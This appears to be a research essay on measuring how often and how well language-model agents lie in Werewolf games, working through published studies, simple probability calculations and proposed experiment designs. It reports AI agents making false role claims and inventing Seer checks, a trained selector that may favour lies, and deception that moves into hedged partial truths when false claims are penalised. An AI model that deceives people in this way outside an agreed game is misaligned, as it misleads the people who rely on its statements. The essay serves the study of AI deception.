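In one of the LSPO games that Xu and colleagues printed in 2025, four village players voted out a Werewolf on the first day, while the other Werewolf voted for player_4, a Villager. The Seer checked player_4 that night and announced that player_4 was innocent. The Seer and the Doctor both cited the stray vote as evidence, and the village voted out the second Werewolf. Had that Werewolf joined the majority on the first day, it would have avoided leaving this evidence without changing the result of the vote.

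### When the Seer should hide

The SLA Seer gave up very little by keeping quiet after checking a player who then died. Werewolves cannot kill each other, so everyone already knew the dead player was innocent. Announcing the check would have exposed the Seer as the Werewolves' next target without telling the village anything about the living players.

A simplified calculation shows what the silence is worth. Suppose six players are alive, the Doctor has no effect, and the village votes at random among the players it cannot rule out. If the Seer speaks up and everyone believes it, the village has one suspect fewer and hits a Werewolf with probability 2/5 instead of 1/3. The other Werewolf then kills the Seer, and the four survivors find the last Werewolf one time in four. The village's chance of winning is

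2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10.

A hidden Seer leaves the first vote at 1/3 but survives the next night three times in four, with a new check to report. That check finds the last Werewolf one time in four. If it clears someone instead, the village guesses among two or three suspects and is right 4/9 of the time on average. A surviving Seer therefore gives the village a chance of 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/9 = 7/12, and the total is

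1/3 × (3/4 × 7/12 + 1/4 × 1/4) = 1/6.

Hiding raises the village's chance from 10 to about 17 per cent. But if the Doctor reliably guards a Seer who speaks up, announcing gives the village at least a 20 per cent chance, and hiding no longer has a clear advantage. The Gemini 3 Pro players in the Game Arena tests played that way.

### What the examples leave out

Xu and colleagues call their discussion of the SLA's behaviours "a qualitative as well as a quantitative study", but they give no counts, so we can't tell how often the last-speaker bluff happened in the games where it was possible.

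The complete games show why hand-picked examples are a poor guide to how often Werewolves make false role claims. Xu and colleagues printed five complete games across the two papers. In the two SLA games without people, the AI Werewolves made six statements. They falsely claimed to be a Villager in two of these and never claimed to be the Seer. In the two LSPO games, the Werewolves made seven statements and claimed no role, though one Werewolf lied about the reason for its vote.

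The only false Seer claim in the five games came from a human Werewolf, who claimed to have checked the AI Doctor and found that it was not a Werewolf. The check was invented but its result was true, which probably helped the Doctor believe the claim. Anyone counting lies has to decide whether to count the false role and the invented check separately.

Thirteen statements are too few to estimate how often either agent makes false statements. They do show that false statements are easy to count, since a full log contains everyone's role and every night action. Xu and colleagues must have had thousands of such logs.

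### Fewer bad lies

The SLA's Werewolves sometimes blurt out their role or contradict their own lies. According to the paper, writing several candidates and letting the selector choose makes accidental confessions much rarer and also reduces contradictions, but Xu and colleagues give no figures for either. The closest available figure comes from Wu and colleagues, whose judges found an obvious blunder in a third of GPT-4's unguided Werewolf speeches.

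Both repairs can make an agent more deceptive without making it lie more. Suppose a Werewolf lies on 50 of 100 turns, contradicts itself in 10 of those lies, and confesses by accident on 5 other turns. The selector could change this in several ways:

| Replacement for the 10 contradictions | Replacement for the 5 confessions | Turns with a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent lies | Quiet remarks | 50 |
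| Consistent lies | False claims to be a Villager | 55 |
| Quiet remarks | Quiet remarks | 40 |

In all three rows, the other players hear 15 fewer giveaways, so the agent should win more often. The SLA's Werewolves showed a small gain when the selector chose their statements. Even if that gain is real, it is consistent with all three rows.

Werewolf agents may not need a trained selector to avoid confessing their role. Xu and colleagues suggest having the model reason as a Werewolf in one call and write its public statement in another. A newer prompted model might also confess less often without either measure.

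### The kinds of statement LSPO learned

For LSPO, Xu and colleagues collected each role's statements from 100 games and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions, coloured by cluster. The plot shows a third cluster of first-round Werewolf statements, in which the agent hid its role or posed as a Villager, in addition to the two already described, false Seer or Doctor claims and accidental confessions.

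In later rounds, confessions no longer appeared on the map, and false Seer claims with fabricated checks formed their own cluster, alongside defences of a teammate. The Seer at first either kept quiet about its role or revealed it. Later it also learned to hide its role while steering the discussion to protect players it had cleared. By the last round, it was asking the whole village to vote together against a Werewolf it had found.

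The LSPO dialogue described earlier shows why a fabricated check works. With three players left, player_1, the real Seer, has cleared player_2 and accused player_3. Player_3, a Werewolf, answers with a fabricated check, claiming to be the Seer and accusing player_1.

Player_2 has the deciding vote and knows only its own role, Villager. The real Seer's check matches that role, but a guess could have matched it too, and player_3 points this out by calling it "a safe way to fake being Seer". Both stories fit everything player_2 knows. Without player_3's claim, player_2 would have had one Seer's report and no reason to doubt it. The lie turns an almost certain defeat into a roughly even chance of winning. Player_3 also speaks last, so the real Seer cannot reply.

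The cluster map does not show how often the agent tells such lies. Xu and colleagues call one cluster smaller than another but give no sizes. Even exact sizes would not reveal how often the agent lies, because one cluster combines hiding one's role with falsely claiming to be a Villager, and only the false claim is a lie.

New clusters are also weak evidence of more lying, since LSPO adds one per role every round regardless. If 200 of 1,000 Werewolf statements are false claims to be the Seer or the Doctor, a later round could split them into groups of 120 and 80. The map would then show two kinds of false claim instead of one, even though the number of lies was still 200. A rare kind of statement, such as an accidental confession, could also remain after training but occur too few times to form its own cluster.

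### How often prompted agents say they deceive

WOLF, a December 2025 benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure deception by prompted Werewolf agents. Its eight players are two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Before each turn in the debate, players bid from 0 to 10 to speak, and higher bidders usually speak first. The village needs a majority vote to remove a player.

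After each statement, the speaker privately labels it as deceptive or not, gives a confidence and names the type of deception. The other players label the same statement and rate how suspicious it was from 0 to 1. A running score then combines the new rating with the old ones:

new score = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × old score.

One suspicious statement counts for more than everything before it. For example, if a player's suspicion of someone was 0.4 and that person's latest statement is scored 0.9, the suspicion score rises to 0.75.

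Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games. The Werewolves won 70, the village won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. These are the speakers' own labels by role:

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 | 76% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 | 74% |
| Villager | 150 | 107 | 71% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 | 69% |

Villagers gain little from lying, yet they called their own statements deceptive almost as often as Werewolves did. The 4-point gap is well under one standard error. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Villagers count hedging and cautious omissions as deception, so the labels cover much more than lying.

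The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its summary reports that Werewolves deceived on 31 per cent of turns, across 7,320 statements. The table by role covers 324 statements and gives Werewolves a rate of 76 per cent. At the reported average of 32.4 statements a game, 324 statements would come from ten games, not a hundred.

A further table sorts 710 statements by type:

| Speaker's label | Statements | Average share of listeners who called it deceptive |
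|---|---|---|
| Honest | 426 | 51.4% |
| Omission | 129 | 57.5% |
| Distortion | 76 | 35.5% |
| Misdirection | 51 | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | 28 | 40.1% |

In Agarwal and colleagues' table, 40 per cent of statements are deceptive, and almost half of those are omissions. Only 4 per cent of all statements are outright fabrications. Some distortions may also be lies, so the rate of lying is probably higher than 4 per cent, but that figure is far below 76 per cent. The table does not split the types of deception by role, so it gives no fabrication rate for Werewolves.

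Listeners were bad at telling which statements the speakers had labelled deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 52 per cent, although their published counts give 57. A player who called every statement deceptive would have been right 72 per cent of the time. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 72 per cent of the time according to the reported total, which is no better than calling every statement deceptive.

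In the paper's table, listeners flagged omissions most often and fabrications less often than honest statements, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that omissions go unnoticed while fabrications get caught. If this result holds up, a prompted Werewolf already gets away with fabrications, and reinforcement learning could lead a policy to choose them more often.

Players with special village roles also drew suspicion when they stayed silent. Average suspicion of the Seer was 57 per cent before it revealed what it knew and 49 per cent afterwards. The calculation about the hidden Seer does not include this added suspicion.

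### Other ways of labelling a lie

The kind of deception depends heavily on the model. *Triadic Werewolf* tested three models using WOLF's program and a longer list of labels. GPT-4.1 never labelled a statement as fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose that label for about 62 per cent of its statements as the Jester, and Llama-3.3-70B favoured misdirection. Each model's style changed little with its role.

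GPT-4.1's Werewolves instead labelled 59 per cent of their statements as "strategic deception", which covers misrepresenting one's role, abilities or intentions. This category includes false role claims, but also almost anything a Werewolf says to look harmless. With a shorter list of labels, GPT-4.1 might have called some of these statements fabrications.

*BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark for honesty in language models, puts a model into a scripted six-player game as a Werewolf whom the Seer has just accused, and asks it to speak. A second model, rather than the speaker, then decides whether the reply is a lie. Every model faces the same situation, which makes them easy to compare. But an accused Werewolf has few honest ways to defend itself, so the result would overstate how often the model lies in a whole game.

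Using the speaker's role as the label is even simpler, but it is a worse measure of lying. Cui and colleagues had five language models guess from a single utterance whether an ordinary Werewolf or an ordinary Villager had spoken, and the guesses were right 61 to 70 per cent of the time. This does not show that the models detected lies. Simple text classifiers also separated the village's special roles from its ordinary Villagers with about 90 per cent accuracy, and that comparison involves no Werewolves. The classifiers were picking up how different roles talk. Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was true, and they warn against reading their results as a measure of lying.

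*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the best records for counting false role claims. Its agents, which run on a DeepSeek model, first choose a move in a fixed format, such as claiming a role or reporting a Seer's check. The model then puts the move into words. The other players hear only the words, but the program stores the move. Role claims and Seer results are marked in the list of moves as ones that "may be false", and a program could count the lies exactly by comparing each stored move with the speaker's real role.

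Li and colleagues studied wording and left role claims out of their analysis of politeness, so they do not report that count. They reworded players' statements in simpler, richer, blunter or friendlier language, kept the content the same, and replayed the same day of the game. Their main result was that other agents' trust in the speaker hardly changed. If this holds for other models, a selector would gain little by picking the more polished of two false Seer claims, and would have to pick a better target or moment to improve the lie.

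### Why the rates cannot be compared with the SLA or LSPO

Neither trained agent has a published lie rate, so the difference between its rate and a prompted agent's can't be calculated. That difference would be misleading even if someone counted the lies in the old SLA logs.

The games used different language models, which matters for both the type of lies and how well they work. The SLA mainly used gpt-3.5-turbo and LSPO used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Agarwal and colleagues do not name the model behind their 100 games. The Werewolves won 70 per cent of games in WOLF, but none of 11 when GPT-4.1 played every seat in a version of *Triadic Werewolf* without the Jester.

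How useful a lie is depends on the game's rules. The SLA's last-speaker bluff depends on a fixed speaking order, whereas in WOLF the accused player can bid 10 and try to answer before the vote. In the game Li and colleagues used, everyone learns a player's role when that player dies, so a Werewolf who gets an innocent player voted out with a fabricated check is exposed at once. In the SLA's game, the village may never learn that the check was false.

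The largest problem is that the two studies label deception differently, and neither counts false statements. In the One Night game, prompted GPT-4 chose a deceptive tactic on 75 per cent of its Werewolf turns, a figure based on what the agent intended before speaking. The similar figure in WOLF, 76 per cent, is based on what the agent said about a statement after making it.

If 50 per cent of Werewolf turns in the SLA's games were counted as deceptive, comparison with WOLF's headline figure of 31 per cent would suggest that the selector added 19 deceptive turns in every 100. Comparison with the 76 per cent in WOLF's table by role would suggest that it removed 26.

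## How to measure the policy's share of the lying

To measure how much lying the selector adds, researchers would have to log every candidate the proposer writes, then compare which ones different selectors choose from the same set. The complete games that Xu and colleagues printed contain only the statements the players made, not the rejected candidates, so nobody can tell whether a Werewolf that lied had an honest alternative.

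For each speaking turn, the log needs the public history, the agent's private record, the three candidates in the order the proposer wrote them, and the probability the selector gave each one. It should also mark any output the model did not write. The Werewolf program in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) replaces invalid outputs with a safe legal action and records each replacement. Without these marks, a reader could mistake a stock remark from the program for an agent's choice to keep quiet.

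### Labelling the candidates

| Label | How to decide |
|---|---|
| False role claim | Compare the claim with the speaker's assigned role |
| Fabricated check | Compare the report with the night actions |
| Accidental reveal | Compare with the Werewolves' assigned roles; judges settle hints |
| Concealing | Two judges find nothing false but something important held back |
| Truthful | Two judges find nothing false and nothing important held back |

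A candidate may need more than one label, as when a Werewolf poses as the Seer and invents a check. Some candidates fit none of the five labels. In the sample turn, the Werewolf misleads by vaguely suggesting that player_2 or player_3 might be the Werewolf, but it doesn't claim a role or a check. A sixth label should cover other misleading statements and record whether they are false. For example, one SLA Werewolf said of the real Seer, "As a Villager myself, I know that player_1 is lying". Both the role claim and the accusation are false, and a program can confirm that the accusation is false because the Seer's check was correct.

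Keyword searches are a poor way to find the claims that a program will compare with the hidden roles. In the game with six people, a human Werewolf said that he was just a Villager and that the Seer should come out. A search for "Seer" would flag this as a Seer claim, but the lie is his claim to be a Villager. In a side analysis, Cui and colleagues used 20 Seer-related keywords to sort statements, and they warn that a match does not show that the speaker claimed to be the Seer.

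### Which labels hold up

Language models can reliably label what a statement openly does, such as accusing a player. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark the suspicions and accusations in 200 seven-player Werewolf games. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of the messages, and the model's labels matched their consensus on 144. An explicit role claim should be about as easy to spot as an accusation, though nobody has published the same check for role claims.

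Judgements about implied meaning are much less reliable. When Li and colleagues reworded Werewolf statements, two researchers independently judged which politeness strategy each version used and whether it kept the original meaning. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between judges from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.77 for the strategy but only 0.14 for the meaning, because one researcher saw far more lost meaning than the other. Deciding whether a true statement misleads is probably more like judging meaning than identifying a strategy.

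Judges also need to know what the speaker knew. Li and colleagues' model judge matched human labels on 91 per cent of the Werewolf statements on which both researchers agreed, but on only 70 per cent of a separate set of feedback on performances, where it recognised one of 14 indirect criticisms. Unlike the human labellers, the model did not know the speaker's real opinion. Similarly, a judge deciding whether a Seer is concealing a check has to know that the Seer made one.

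The judges should not know which picker chose a candidate or who won the game. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) hid the training stage and the game's result from the model that labelled its agents' speeches. It also kept a label only if the quotation supporting it appeared word for word in the speech. The quotation check catches invented quotations, but a judge can still misread a real one.

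High agreement between judges is not enough if they are judging the wrong thing. Cui and colleagues' three human raters agreed closely on how defensive or emotional a statement sounded, but those ratings don't show whether it was true. The study's word counts were even less robust. Werewolves scored higher than Villagers on emotional language, but removing one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), cut the gap from 0.139 to 0.002 on the researchers' scale.

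Writing style is a poor substitute for the hidden record in human games too. For *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018), de Ruiter and Kachergis collected more than 700 online games of Mafia and trained a classifier to identify players with deceptive roles. Even for players who had written at least 5,000 words, its average precision was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for guessing. The self-labels that Agarwal and colleagues collected can't replace the record either, because they cover hedging and omission as well as lying.

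### Three pickers, the same candidates

With the candidates labelled, the researchers can compare the selector's choices with those of the language model and a random draw, using the same lists at the same points in the same games. The language model should choose from each list several times, with the options reshuffled each time, because models often favour the first option.

The selector does not need to make actual draws, because its probabilities are known. Over *T* turns, its rate of lying is

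(1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵢ *p*ₜᵢ · *l*ₜᵢ,

where *p*ₜᵢ is the probability of candidate *i* on turn *t*, and *l*ₜᵢ is 1 if that candidate is a lie and 0 if not. If a list has one lie and the selector gives it a probability of 0.6, the turn adds 0.6 to the sum. For a random draw it adds 1/3. Turns on which all three candidates are lies, or none are, cannot separate the pickers.

In an invented example, researchers log 200 Werewolf turns with 600 candidates, 180 of which (30 per cent) contain a false role claim.

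| Picker | Turns with a false role claim | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 36 | 18% |
| Random draw | 60 expected | 30% |
| Selector | 66 | 33% |

The selector's rate of false claims is 15 points higher than the language model's, but choosing at random among the candidates would account for 12 of those points. Most of the increase therefore comes from removing the language model's bias against false claims, and only 3 points come from the selector's preference for them.

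The request for variety may also have contributed to the rise, since it affects every candidate after the first. Suppose 22 per cent of first candidates contain a false role claim, compared with 34 per cent of second and third candidates. The average is still 30 per cent, but lies have become more common before the policy picks a candidate.

For LSPO, the researchers could instead give each round's model the same game records and compare how often it writes a lie.

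### How many turns are enough

If the 200 turns were independent and the selector made one draw on each, the standard error of its 33 per cent would be

√(0.33 × 0.67 / 200) = 0.033,

or 3.3 points. The random draw's 30 per cent comes directly from the labels and has no sampling error for these lists, so the 3-point gap is less than one standard error. The gap of 15 points between the selector and the language model has a standard error of about 4.3 if the two samples are separate, which puts it 3.5 standard errors from zero. Using the same turns for both will usually reduce the error, because only turns on which the two pickers differ add noise.

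But turns from the same game are not independent. A Werewolf who claims to be the Seer on the first day will probably repeat the claim on the second, and its teammate may avoid making a rival claim. The two SLA games without people had three Werewolf statements each, so 200 turns would come from about 67 games. With *m* turns per game and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

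1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 2, and the 200 turns count as only 100 independent ones. The standard error of the selector's rate rises from 3.3 to 4.7 points. Confirming a 3-point difference from chance at two standard errors would then take nearly 2,000 turns, or about 650 games, somewhat more than the 500 in which SLA agents played the Werewolves in the 2024 tournament.

Researchers can estimate the error without guessing ρ by resampling whole games. Li and colleagues drew games at random from their set, with repeats allowed, recalculated the result, and did this 2,000 times. The spread of the results gives the error and accounts for the correlation between turns of the same game.

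### When the agent lies and whether the lie works

A selector could match the random draw's overall rate of false claims and still have learned when to make them. Suppose that 50 of the 200 invented turns come from a Werewolf who speaks last when nobody has claimed to be the Seer. The selector makes a false role claim on 30 of those turns (60 per cent) and on 36 of the other 150 (24 per cent), so its total is still 66. If false claims are 30 per cent of the candidates in both groups, the selector has learned to favour them when nobody can answer.

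Averages have hidden such patterns in other games. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tracked how often models broke their commitments over ten rounds of several games. In Diners, Claude broke all of its commitments in the first round and 6 per cent in the second. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT's rate rose from 10 per cent at the start to more than 30 per cent by the fifth round. For Werewolf, the log should therefore record who has already claimed to be the Seer and how many players have yet to speak.

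Consistency is easy to check with a running table of every role and inspection result each player has claimed. The right measure is the share of liars who contradict themselves, counting only those who speak again after lying, because a Werewolf voted out on the first day has no chance to contradict itself later.

Success is harder to measure, because when the village votes out an innocent player whom the liar accused, it might have done so without the lie. When Li and colleagues replayed days of Werewolf without changing a word, 14 to 16 per cent of the other players' votes still changed. To measure a lie's effect, researchers would have to replay the vote many times with the lie and many times with another candidate from the same list, then compare the results.

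Researchers could also ask the listeners what they believe. Yang and colleagues showed 40 open-weight models the game from a village player's position and had them rate their suspicion of the accused from −3 to +3 before and after each of 1,224 messages. A direct accusation raised suspicion by an average of 0.74 points when it came from a Werewolf and 0.98 when it came from a village player. When the listener already trusted the speaker, the increases were nearly equal, at 0.96 points for Werewolves and 0.94 for village players. A lie may therefore succeed because of honest-sounding statements the selector picked earlier, and scoring the lie alone would miss their effect.

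Training can change how often lies succeed without changing how often agents tell them. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with an incentive to deceive did so 51 per cent of the time. Only training towards honesty combined with a reward for outcomes clearly lowered that rate, to 40 per cent. In a separate condition without the incentive, fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception raised the success rate of lies from 41 per cent to 76 or 77 per cent. The success rate rose whether the training was meant to favour honesty or the business, so learning from such dialogues seems to have mattered more than the goal.

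### Why whole games can give a different answer

Comparing pickers at fixed turns isolates the choice itself. In a whole game, each choice also changes what comes later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the language model makes a false claim on 20 per cent of first-day turns and the selector on 30 per cent. On the second day, Werewolves who have already made the claim repeat it 80 per cent of the time, and the others make one 10 per cent of the time, whichever picker is in charge. If everyone survives, the second-day rates are

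0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24 per cent for the language model, and

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 per cent for the selector.

The two pickers behave identically when given the same second-day turn, but they differ by 7 points over whole games because the selector more often has an earlier lie to maintain.

The bias can also run the other way. A lie that gets an innocent player voted out on the first day may end the game that night, leaving the liar no more turns in which to lie. An agent that lies well could tell fewer lies per game than one that lies badly. Researchers need both tests, with lies counted per turn and per game. The fixed turns should also come from games played by each selector, since a selector that steers games into unusual situations may choose differently there.

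### Taking the lies away

To measure how much lying helps a Werewolf, and not just how often it lies, the researchers could remove every lying candidate from its list, have the proposer write replacements until the list has three candidates again, and see how far the win rate falls. In a control group, they should remove honest candidates equally often, because rewriting the list may itself lower the win rate. Detecting a drop in the Werewolves' win rate from 0.70 to 0.65 at two standard errors would take about 700 games per version.

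The loss could be small. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us* with Llama 3.2 and found that agents mostly deceived with vague or hedged statements, rarely with outright falsehoods. Deception had no reliable link to winning, but agents deceived more under social pressure. Removing lies is a better test than a correlation because, if players lie most when they are already in trouble, a correlation will make lies look useless even when they help.

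The test also needs both the selector's training partners and opponents it has never met, because its lies could add many wins against the former and none against the latter. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on the results of three hidden-role games, including Werewolf. Across six games, its win rate on the side that has to stay hidden rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against the model it had trained against, but stayed at 37.5 per cent against a model it had never met.

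### Putting a price on false claims

The other intervention is to retrain the selector with a penalty for every false role claim or fabricated check. Under the SLA's reward, a penalty of 10 points equals 5 percentage points of winning probability, so the selector should give up any lie that improves its chance of winning by less than that. Repeating the training with penalties of 2, 10 and 40 points would show which lies improve that chance the most.

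Misleading true statements may replace the lies. A Werewolf that avoids posing as the Seer because of the penalty might instead remark that player_1 has been oddly quiet, which can be true and still get an innocent player voted out. The penalty would seem to work if the researchers counted only false claims.

Deception can also shift from one form to another without a penalty. He and colleagues tested their models outside the games, in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsification fell from 47 to 31 per cent, while partial lies rose from 27 to 45 per cent, so their combined share barely changed, from 74 to 76 per cent. The researchers in the Werewolf test would therefore have to count all six labels before and after the penalty, and measure how much the remaining statements mislead listeners.

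### What the split says about responsibility

The SLA's proposer writes the lies under a role instruction, while its selector learns which statements to use mainly from winning and losing. If false claims are common among the candidates and the selector picks them no more often than chance, the lying comes from the language model and its instructions. If the selector picks them far more often than chance, it has learned to do so from the reward.

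Swapping the instructions would separate the effect of the role from the model's own habits. Cui and colleagues did this with six models, which wrote a statement for the same moment in a game either as an ordinary Villager or as a Werewolf told to speak like a Villager. The Werewolf versions used more words expressing certainty, but the researchers had changed both the role and the speaking goal. With the SLA, researchers could change only the role and compare the share of lies among the candidates.

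Permission to lie makes a difference, but models may lie without it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents announce their next move in a survival game and compared the announcement with what they did. The two differed 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time with it, though some mismatches may have been changes of plan. Adding a sentence to the SLA's prompt that permits or forbids lying would be an easy further test.

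If a game agent has no language model, its lying can't be divided between a model and a policy. Solly, a program trained by self-play for the bidding game Liar's Poker, tended to use one kind of bid to bluff more than human players did. Its bluffs came from the rules and the training, since nothing else proposed its bids. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) puts Solly and an agent trained to mislead opponents in hidden-role games in its lowest risk category.

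Measuring how much of the lying comes from the language model and how much from the policy can help engineers decide which to change, but both result from human decisions. Xu and colleagues warned participants in a consent form that the agent might make dishonest statements and that its behaviour did not reflect the researcher's values or intentions. The researchers still chose the game, wrote the instructions and decided that the reward would ignore honesty.
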